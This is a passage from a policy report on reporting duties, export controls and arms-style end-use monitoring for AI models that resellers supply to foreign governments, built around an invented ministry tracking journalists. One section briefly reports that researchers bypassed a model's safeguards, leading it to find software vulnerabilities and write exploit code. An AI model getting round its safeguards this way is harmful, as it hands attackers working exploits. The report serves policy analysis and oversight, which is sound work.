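None of the American deadlines applies to a reseller or regional provider, unless it trains frontier models itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a memorandum from New York's governor that lets a developer state the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified the model. This is reasonable if the developer couldn't find out more, but it also allows uninformative reports.

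California's emergency office must also accept reports from the public. An employee of the regional provider could write to it about the ministry, but SB 53 protects only certain employees of the developer from retaliation.

Congress may replace these state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require large developers to publish plans for incident response and other risks and undergo annual independent audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, says it would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. It warns that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after 23 July, when the House received the bill and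 referred it to committee. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

### Would anyone have to report the ministry?

If the ministry only tracks the journalists, probably nobody has to report it. The ministry is outside the EU, so it has no duty under EU law to breach. Under California's SB 53, the officers' involvement alone makes it hard to call the tracking a crime by a model acting without human oversight, and nothing suggests that the model escaped anyone's control. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report even if officers used the model's answers to find and kill 60 people.

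The outcome may be different if one of the detained journalists dies in custody, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models can treat a death as a serious incident even if an AI system led to it only indirectly. The duty to report such incidents doesn't expressly require the death to happen in the EU. If the model's answers led the officers to the journalist, the developer would arguably have to tell the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. The developer could reply that the officers caused the death and that the system hadn't malfunctioned. The Act's definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, so it could include deliberate misuse, but how regulators would apply it to a foreign police force is unsettled.

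Article 73 will be less useful here even after 2027, because it requires providers to report an incident to the EU country where it occurred. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that doesn't know where the incident occurred should use the deployer's business location. If the deployer is a foreign ministry, that location would be outside the EU.

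| What the ministry does | EU model rules and code | EU Article 73, from December 2027 | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks journalists at home | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Detains one, who then dies in custody | Arguably reportable to the AI Office within 10 days | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Has embassy staff follow an exile in Berlin | Arguably reportable within 15 days, if it breaches EU fundamental-rights duties | Arguably reportable to a German authority, unless national security is the only purpose | Probably not reportable |

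Any EU report depends on the developer learning of the incident. If the ministry uses disconnected servers, the developer may first learn of it from the newspaper story, and may be unable to tell whether the story is about its model. The ministry's own government would presumably know already, but none of these rules requires anyone to tell the journalists.

This gap looks partly deliberate. The American laws concern catastrophes, and a state legislature has good reason not to demand a report every time someone misuses a chatbot. The EU's high-risk rules come from product safety law, where national authorities supervise goods in their own markets. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for those authorities. Neither approach fits well when a government deliberately uses a working product against its own citizens.

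### Voluntary alerts

Companies can share information even when no law requires it. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the document sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

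In the invented case, if the developer cut off the ministry and warned other developers, the warning could make it harder for the ministry to continue with a competitor's model. But Google would not be committed to sharing a warning of its own, and no warning can stop the ministry from downloading open weights. Confidentiality terms like Anthropic's may also hinder such warnings.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, has had an agreement since 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement clearly covers new ways to bypass a model's safeguards. It is less clear that members would report one another's government customers, and a company that did so based on a single newspaper story could harm a ministry that had done nothing wrong.

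### What can the journalists do?

A journalist harmed by the interior ministry first has to discover that a model was involved. If she does, she would normally turn to her own country's courts, but they may be unwilling or afraid to rule against the ministry.

Suing the ministry in the United States is unlikely to work, because foreign states are generally immune there. An American citizen living in Maryland, known in court as Kidane, accused Ethiopia's government of infecting his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed his case in 2017 because the alleged wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. A journalist tracked in her own country would have an even weaker claim.

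The developer has no such immunity. She could sue it for negligence in its home state, arguing that it should have foreseen and prevented the misuse. The developer would probably answer that the ministry caused the harm, that it couldn't see the requests, and that the case belongs in another country's courts. The Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law, offers little help. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), a case about child slavery on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, the Supreme Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States did not tie the abuse closely enough to the United States. If she won, a contract like Anthropic's standard terms could require the regional provider to cover the damages.

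An American court may soon say more about developers' duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about its safety. Because the plaintiff is the state, a victory wouldn't compensate anyone abroad, but it might help later claimants argue that developers must monitor how people use their models.

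In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for wrongful detention or loss of privacy. The directive concerns products supplied in the EU, so it would rarely help someone whose own government bought the system elsewhere. The AI Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach, but in this case there may be no breach to report.

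One remaining option for the journalist is to complain to an OECD national contact point. Countries that have adopted the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, including the United States, have these offices to handle complaints about such companies. She wouldn't need to prove that the developer broke the law, only to raise a credible issue under the guidelines. The office can offer mediation, but it can't order the developer to pay her, and the developer can refuse to take part.

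## What do export rules require once a model leaves the developer's country?

The developer's own government, unlike an OECD contact point, can give the developer orders. Export controls let a state decide which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. In the United States, most commercial technology comes under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. An exporter may need a licence, and BIS can attach conditions to it. The regulations still apply once an item is abroad, so a company that sends it on from one foreign country to another may also need a licence.

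A regional provider's obligations under export rules depend mostly on whether it receives chips, a copy of the model, or only the model's answers.

### Chips, weights and answers

BIS controls advanced chips most closely. It requires a licence to send them to China and some other countries. Since November 2023 it has also required one to send them to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement covers the companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. A Chinese company therefore can't lawfully avoid it by taking delivery in Dubai.

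Chip licences can carry detailed conditions. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions for case-by-case review include independent testing in the United States, know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

Sending model weights to a server in another country is an export. But export regulations no longer have a category for weights, so a developer usually needs a licence only for other reasons, such as an embargoed destination, a recipient on one of the government's restricted lists, or a known weapons use. The regulations do not cover open weights.

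BIS has traditionally not treated remote use as an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export regulations. BIS similarly held that a US company does not export software by letting a foreigner use it on a US server, as long as the foreigner can't download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology.

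By that reasoning, a foreign police unit that sends prompts to a model in Virginia has received no export. Sanctions law can still forbid the sale, and developers' contracts contain export clauses. But neither is likely to stop a police force not under sanctions from using the model to rank informants' names.

| What the regional provider receives | Usual US position in December 2026 | What the seller has to find out |
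|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licence for many destinations, and for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Who owns the buyer, where the chips will go, and whether such companies will use them remotely on a large scale |
| Closed model weights | An export, but usually no licence | Whether the destination, recipient or known use is restricted |
| Open weights | Outside the regulations | Nothing |
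| Access to a model on US servers | Traditionally not an export | Whether the customer is under sanctions |

### The rule on model weights that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control the export of some model weights. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights almost anywhere, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. Published weights were exempt.

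The rule also made it a warning sign for cloud companies if a customer headquartered outside the favoured countries wanted computing power to train a model that large, because BIS saw a substantial risk that the weights would end up abroad.

The United Arab Emirates was not one of the 18 allies, so a developer would probably have needed a licence to give an Abu Dhabi provider its own copy of a frontier model. BIS would then have had a record of who held the weights and where, but it would have learned much less about the provider's customers. The licence requirement was meant to keep the weights away from rival states, and it would not have applied to a provider that bought access through an API.

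Most of the duties were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026.

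Both sides had a reasonable case. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, which is a good reason to check who gets a copy. But a government that needs Washington's permission may prefer a supplier that doesn't require it, and open-weight models were already available to anyone.

### Renting chips in a third country

The rule that removed 4E091 also narrowed the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) earlier position on remote access. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop people from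 using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 chip scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, whether in one data centre or several linked ones.

Unusually, the duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving such a company above the threshold, its owner or operator may need a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

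The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. A Malaysian regional provider in Kuala Lumpur could have to wait for its supplier to obtain a licence, while an American company with a data centre in the same city would not, provided the exporter met the reporting requirements.

Suppose the invented provider runs the developer's model on American chips. It serves its 200 government agencies and also rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese engineering company. It has to investigate the engineering company and deal with the licence. The police unit, however, might need only a fraction of one server to rank the people its informants name. If the unit's country is not under an arms embargo, the provider has no reason under this rule to ask what the police are doing.

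Congress has considered two bills that would go further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would allow cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

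The second bill is more relevant to misuse by a customer, because confidentiality is one of the things that discourages a cloud company from reporting a customer. But the bill's sponsors were concerned with China and other adversaries, and it is unclear whether a company could rely on it to report a friendly country's police.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government went well beyond its traditional view of what counts as an export. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying system. Mythos 5, which was for partners working on cyber defence, had fewer safeguards.

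On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter barring every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

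US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This may be why the order covered people in the United States, but it doesn't explain why using a hosted model counted as an export. Anthropic said the government had cited "national security authorities", but Anthropic's statements do not identify the legal provision.

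The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so others could check its claim.

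The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to become available again to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic said it would restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

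Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
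- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic did not call these commitments conditions for the models' return and described them as partly a continuation of earlier work. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. His remark suggests that the talks covered more than one software fix, but it doesn't show what the government asked for.

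None of the commitments mentions resellers or foreign governments' use of the models, but the promise to report patterns of misuse could still matter. If Anthropic noticed that a foreign ministry was using Claude to track journalists, it might tell the US government, although no incident-reporting law would clearly require it to. The US government might then do nothing, particularly if the ministry belonged to an ally.

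### What it takes to cut off part of a chain

Anthropic had to cut off everyone because the order divided users by nationality, which the company could not check quickly enough. A reseller might know its customers' names and countries, but a customer's employees may not all be nationals of the country where it is based. An American hospital with one Canadian doctor would have had the same problem.

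The invented provider would have found it easier to work out whom the order covered. Nearly all the staff of its 200 agencies are foreign nationals, so the order would have applied to almost the whole account. The hospital authority, the tax office and the police would all have lost access to the model, although the government was concerned about a weakness in the model, not how any of them used it.

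If the order had named only the police unit, the developer could have blocked that unit alone, provided each request carried a code for the agency that sent it. The codes that help a developer find misuse would also let it obey a narrow order.

Anthropic could obey within hours because it could still cut off access to the models. Commerce would have needed a foreign government's cooperation to switch off a copy on that government's disconnected servers.

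Restoring a service can also take longer when it runs through intermediaries. A ministry that used Fable 5 through a cloud company had to wait for that platform as well as for Commerce and Anthropic. A provider that promises a government continuous service would be wise to have another model tested and ready.

One argument for the order is its speed, since neither a voluntary code nor a lawsuit would normally stop a dangerous service the same evening. But Anthropic received little explanation, and its customers had no chance to object. The company says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The episode also gives a foreign ministry a reason to want a model that an American official can't turn off, though that may leave nobody outside the ministry able to stop its misuse.

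### What the exports program asks of sellers

While BIS restricts some exports, another part of the Commerce Department promotes them. Under an executive order, the International Trade Administration runs a program to sell complete packages of American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries. In April, its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to apply. American officials then offer foreign governments and companies a "menu" of the chosen packages.

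Each consortium needs a lead company, called the anchor member. It must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent company, and it must have international experience and the capacity to manage deliveries in several countries. The anchor submits the proposal and is the program's single point of contact. The notice doesn't make the anchor responsible for how a customer uses the package.

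A package has to cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, cloud services and related infrastructure
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models and systems
4. security for those models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, with defence and government administration among the examples.

The largest supplier by value in each layer must belong to the consortium. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An American company can instead qualify by adapting and supporting an open-weight model, unless the model's developer is from a "country of concern", as US defence legislation defines the term. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country.

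The ban on countries of concern applies throughout the supply chain. Companies based in such a country, or majority-owned or controlled from one, can't be members, subcontractors or local implementation partners. Local implementation partners are companies in the buyer's market that install, adapt or maintain the system or train its users, so a regional provider could easily be one.

The consortium usually doesn't have to name local partners that aren't members, unless Commerce needs their names to calculate how much of the hardware is American. It can describe them, and it must explain in broad terms who will build, own, operate and support the package. Commerce may therefore approve a package without knowing which company will adapt the model's safeguards or read its traffic.

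Applicants must describe their export compliance program and identify any destinations, uses or users that might raise export control or other national security issues. Under the notice, applicants who don't know the end users yet can give preliminary information without identifying them. This makes sense when a consortium is making a standing offer and has no buyer yet.

The notice does not require monitoring of use after the sale. Any transaction must comply with export law and any licence conditions, so BIS could require monitoring through a licence. But a package that gives a ministry access to a model on US servers might not need a licence. Applicants must also describe privacy and security measures, which should help protect the system from intruders, but the notice does not address protecting the public from a ministry with authorised access.

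Commerce considers the proposed end use and end users, among other national security factors, when deciding whether to approve a package. If the buyer is unknown, it can judge only the kind of customer the consortium expects. The notice doesn't mention human rights.

### Thirty-three packages, then single deals

Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then the scheme was called the American SI Exports Program. The government now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" under another executive order, so the new name doesn't mean that the packages contain more advanced AI.

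Chosen packages get priority in diplomatic support, export licence reviews and referrals for federal financing, though the April notice does not guarantee a licence or a loan. One package comes from the software company Salesforce, which combines its own models with those of other developers.

A second route, for single deals, was due to open on 30 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* explains that companies can form a group in response to a specific opportunity and offer only the layers that the deal needs. These "on-demand" applications would be better suited to questions about use, because the opportunity is already identified and the buyer is probably known. Commerce could ask an interior ministry what it wanted the model for, which company would operate it locally and who would investigate complaints, and then make continued support depend on the answers.

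Supporters of the program say that countries will buy AI from somebody, and that American suppliers are preferable to those from a rival state. That is a fair point about security, but if no outsider can monitor the servers, an American model gives the public little more protection than a Chinese one.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) also criticise the program in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They want the government to use it as economic statecraft, not simply to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If the government's help changes who wins a contract, it could ask for end-use checks in return for cheaper finance or a faster licence. Companies that would have made the sale without that help have less reason to accept such terms.

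### Conditions on the Gulf deals

The US government supervises the large data-centre projects in the Gulf more closely because they need chips that require export approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. It said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but published few details.

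The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement on Qatar a year later, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), is a little more specific. It says Qatar can receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in the country. The deal includes requirements on physical access, remote access and KYC, and BIS will continually monitor compliance. Commerce describes the security requirements as similar to those in earlier deals in the region, presumably including the UAE's.

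This is the strongest continuing supervision in current US rules on AI exports, and it somewhat resembles the checks arms exporters make on their buyers. If Commerce releases the chips in stages, it can also withhold later shipments from a host that breaks the terms, which gives it more leverage than a single sale would.

The published requirements still seem designed to stop theft and to keep rivals from using the chips. If a Gulf provider rents computing power to a shell company that a Chinese firm secretly owns, a good KYC check should reveal the owner. But if the same provider runs a model for its own country's interior ministry, the ministry would pass the check because it is who it claims to be. It could then use the model to track journalists without breaking any condition that Commerce has made public. The full agreements may contain limits on use, but people outside the deals can't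 tell.

Since 2020, BIS policy has included human rights among the factors in most licence decisions, but this matters only when an export needs a licence. In July 2024, BIS proposed new licence requirements for exports to police and other security agencies in arms-embargoed countries, but the Biden administration left office without adopting them. The proposed requirements would not have covered police in most of the countries where American companies want to sell AI.

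### How the EU and China differ

The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, comes closer to addressing abuse by buyers. It has a provision for surveillance products that are not on the ordinary control list. If an exporter learns through its own checks that a buyer intends to use such a product for internal repression or serious human rights violations, it must tell its national authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence.

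The product must, however, be specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. A general-purpose model doesn't meet that requirement, but an application that a European regional provider built on the model to track people's phones might, so the provider could have a duty that the model's developer does not. The regulation also wouldn't apply to a sale from California to an African ministry that involved no European exporter.

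China uses export controls mainly to keep valuable technology at home and away from military rivals. In 2020 it added some language and personalised recommendation technologies to the list of technologies that need permission for export, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. For items on its control list, its Export Control Law also requires the end user to promise not to change the use or pass the item on without permission. Chinese developers nevertheless publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download, so a foreign police force can run one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on its own servers without promising the Chinese government anything about how the model will be used.

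## How do arms exporters check what buyers do with weapons?

A foreign government that buys American weapons has to promise how it will use them, and American officials check on it afterwards. This practice, called end-use monitoring, has a long public record because auditors, mainly the Government Accountability Office (GAO), report on it to Congress. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), the United States is the world's largest arms supplier, and its transfers reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024.

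### What the buyer promises

Congress made monitoring a legal duty in 1996, when it added section 40A to the Arms Export Control Act. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*, requires the president to run a program that provides "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that buyers obey American conditions on use, transfer and security, and use the items for the purposes for which they received them. The duty continues if a weapon passes to a third country. Ordinary commercial AI models are not "defense articles", so the section doesn't cover them.

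The Defense Security Cooperation Agency manages arms sales between governments for the Pentagon. *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of its manual, sets out what a buyer must agree to. The buyer must use the items only for their intended purpose, protect them about as well as American forces would, and let US officials observe how it uses them. It also needs written consent before it gives an item to anyone outside its own government. Freight forwarders are the only outside agents exempt, so a ministry that sends its night-vision goggles to a private repair shop without consent has broken the agreement. By that standard, a ministry would need the exporter's permission to let a local contractor run its AI model.

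The promise about purpose can allow a wide range of uses. If an agreement doesn't state a purpose, the purposes listed in the law apply, including legitimate self-defence and internal security. A police force that drives American trucks at demonstrators may breach an agreement that supplied the trucks for border patrols, but if the agreement mentions internal security, the force can argue that it complied.

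Passing an item on, known as retransfer, requires an application to the State Department. The form has 15 questions, including who will receive the item, what they will use it for and whether an intermediary is involved. The applicant must describe any intermediary's role and give an address and a contact. The new recipient must sign its own promises, normally through its foreign ministry, so that they bind its whole government. If the recipient is a private company, the government with jurisdiction over it must sign as well.

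Handling these requests takes a lot of work. Before the war in Ukraine, the State Department received roughly 800 a year, and each usually took 30 to 90 days, according to GAO's *Ukraine* (2024). If the regional provider in the invented example needed consent for each of its 200 government agencies, that company alone would increase the department's prewar annual caseload by a quarter.

A buyer that commits a "substantial" violation loses its eligibility for further sales. The president can let cash sales continue by certifying that ending them would significantly harm American security, although Congress can overrule this. The government can also suspend a sales contract in compelling circumstances, or revoke a company's export licence without notice. These powers can block future deliveries, but they don't recover weapons the buyer already has.

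### Blue Lantern checks on commercial sales

American companies can also sell weapons directly to foreign customers if the State Department grants a licence. The department checks these sales through a program called Blue Lantern. Officials may check a sale before they grant the licence, before the goods leave, or after the goods arrive. They try to confirm that the foreign parties and the order are genuine and that the goods reached the right place.

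*Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the latest figures, for fiscal year 2025. Officials opened checks on more than 390 licences and applications in 82 countries. They closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavourable. The year before, the share was more than a third, according to the firm's *Defense export checks find continued problems*.

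| Leading causes of an unfavourable result | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about a foreign party, or an unreliable one | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or its receipt | 10 | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that a foreign party exists | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

Some cases in 2025 presumably had more than one cause, since the causes add up to 118 and 27% of 350 is only about 95. Refusal to cooperate contributed to over half of the cases.

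A check can be rated unfavourable without evidence that weapons were diverted. In fiscal year 2022, officials rated 67 of 226 closed cases unfavourable but documented no diversion and found three unauthorised re-exports or retransfers, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern end use monitoring report*. The unfavourable rate is also a poor guide to arms exports in general, because officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help them choose cases. They check very few sales, around 1% of licences and applications in fiscal year 2020, according to National Law Review's *Blue Lantern report FY2020 end use monitoring defense articles and defense services*.

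Officials check whether the parties to a sale exist and who ordered what partly because of brokers and other middlemen. The Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* places brokering under Blue Lantern along with exports. If a licence application names a trading company in one country and an air force in another, officials can visit the company's address and ask the air force whether it ordered the parts. If the air force has never heard of the deal, the trading company may have a different buyer in mind. An AI developer could similarly ask a few of a provider's supposed customers whether they are customers, which would make a false name in the provider's records much easier to catch.

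### Golden Sentry checks on government sales

The Pentagon runs a program called Golden Sentry to monitor weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. Staff at American embassies do most of the checking, and how much they check depends on the item.

Most equipment, from helmets to tanks, gets routine monitoring. Embassy staff watch for misuse whenever they visit a base or meet local officers, and they must record at least one check every quarter. GAO's *Ukraine*, an audit from March 2024, reports that checking one item out of all the routinely monitored equipment in a country meets this requirement, even if staff only see the item on a local news broadcast. If a country misused 100 of 10,000 such items, four random checks a year would have about a 4% chance of including any of the 100, and staff would still have to see the item while it was being misused.

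Enhanced monitoring is much stricter. It applies to items such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision devices. For most of these items, American inspectors must certify the storage site before delivery. Embassy staff then inspect the site and count the items by serial number every year. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if he found a broken one, examined the missile for tampering.

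An item can qualify for DSCA's enhanced monitoring if its loss would expose American military technology or encrypted communications, or if terrorists could easily carry and hide it. The criteria do not include the risk that the buyer's own police will abuse the item.

DSCA also sends teams from headquarters, usually with long notice. It publishes a two-year plan, the embassy tells the buyer about the visit, and 90 days ahead DSCA confirms which items it wants to inspect. The notice does little harm to a stock count, since a country that has lost a missile can't easily produce another with the same serial number, but it would defeat an inspection for misuse, because a unit can behave well for a week. For suspected violations, DSCA can order a special assessment at shorter notice.

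### Where a weapon is and what it does

Section 40A covers both the location of weapons and their use, but the checks mostly address location. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect use for unauthorised purposes. Two years later, the Pentagon said it was working with the State Department on a study of the question.

The war in Yemen shows how much these checks leave out. Saudi Arabia and the UAE received at least $54.6 billion in military support through the Pentagon between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, most of it weapons and services that they bought, according to *Yemen* (2022) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Despite extensive reports of harm to civilians, GAO found that the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated possible unauthorised use of the equipment. The department disputed GAO's overall conclusion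 and said it had supplied documents on its oversight. But according to Aruba Today's *GAO*, officials at US Central Command, which covers the region, said they didn't know how embassy staff would find out whether the two countries had hit anything other than legitimate military targets.

An inspector who counted the bombs in a Saudi depot could learn that there were fewer than last year, but not how the rest had been used. Outsiders often knew more about that. In August 2018, an air strike hit a school bus in the Yemeni town of Dahyan and killed dozens of children. CNN worked with munitions experts to identify the bomb from its fragments as American-made.

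The United States gave Guatemala's government 220 Jeeps between 2013 and 2018 to fight crime. The Jeeps stayed with the government, but officials allegedly used some of them to intimidate diplomats from August 2018 to October 2021, according to GAO's *Northern Triangle*. The Pentagon and the State Department at first recorded only one allegation, but GAO found that they had examined at least five, according to Air Force Times' *US donated military vehicles misused in Guatemala, watchdog says* (2022). Neither department had a policy for recording such allegations, so neither could easily notice a pattern.

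A suspicious use may not be a violation if the agreement is vague. In one case in GAO's 2025 audit, DSCA reported that a country might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and it told the embassy to clarify the requirements. An AI contract that permits "national security purposes" would make a similar decision likely.

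The US Leahy laws bar assistance to foreign military and police units if there is credible information that they have committed gross human rights violations. Officials must assess the particular unit, not only the country, which would be a useful approach for an AI provider serving 200 agencies. But the laws generally don't apply to weapons that a country buys with its own money.

### Ukraine and weapons that change hands

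On-site checks can also fail, particularly in a war. When the United States evacuated most of its embassy staff from Kyiv in February 2022, it could no longer monitor weapons in the usual way. Staff later returned in smaller numbers but couldn't visit most areas outside the capital. In December 2022 DSCA allowed Ukrainian officials to do the required checks themselves and report the results. They used video calls, emails, text messages and American barcode scanners.

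In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had no accurate inventory by serial number for over $1 billion of sensitive equipment, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024) reported. The poor records are not evidence of theft, and Ukrainian forces had fired or lost many of the weapons in battle. Pentagon officials said self-reporting gave them information they could not have collected otherwise. Still, by October 2023 the Pentagon had not formally evaluated whether this new arrangement worked.

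Self-reporting makes more sense for counting weapons than for monitoring how a buyer uses what it bought. Ukraine wanted more missiles, so it had a reason to account for the ones it had, and American officials could later compare serial numbers. A police force that uses a model to track journalists has no similar reason to report it.

The closest parallel to AI resale is the transfer to Ukraine of weapons that other countries had bought from the United States. By spring 2024, the State Department had approved 212 requests for these transfers, 44 of which included items that needed enhanced monitoring. GAO's August 2024 audit found that the Pentagon, which had to monitor these weapons, often didn't know about an approval until the weapons entered Ukraine, and sometimes not even then. Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department verified delivery. In nine of the 79 approval letters GAO reviewed,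 the State Department didn't ask the donor to tell anyone when the transfer was complete.

The State Department also approved 117 retransfers or re-exports to Ukraine of items that other countries had bought commercially. They were worth about $1.1 billion. As of March 2024, the department had done one Blue Lantern check on items re-exported to Ukraine.

The department processed the requests quickly and refused none. But an approval records only that a transfer is allowed, not whether it happened. Similarly, an AI developer that authorises a reseller to serve ten countries knows only where the reseller may sell, unless the reseller later reports which ministries it signed up.

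Records can be poor in peacetime too. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that American staff had not consistently monitored equipment in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay, and had made mistakes in annual inventories, site inspections and quarterly routine checks.

### What happens after someone reports a violation

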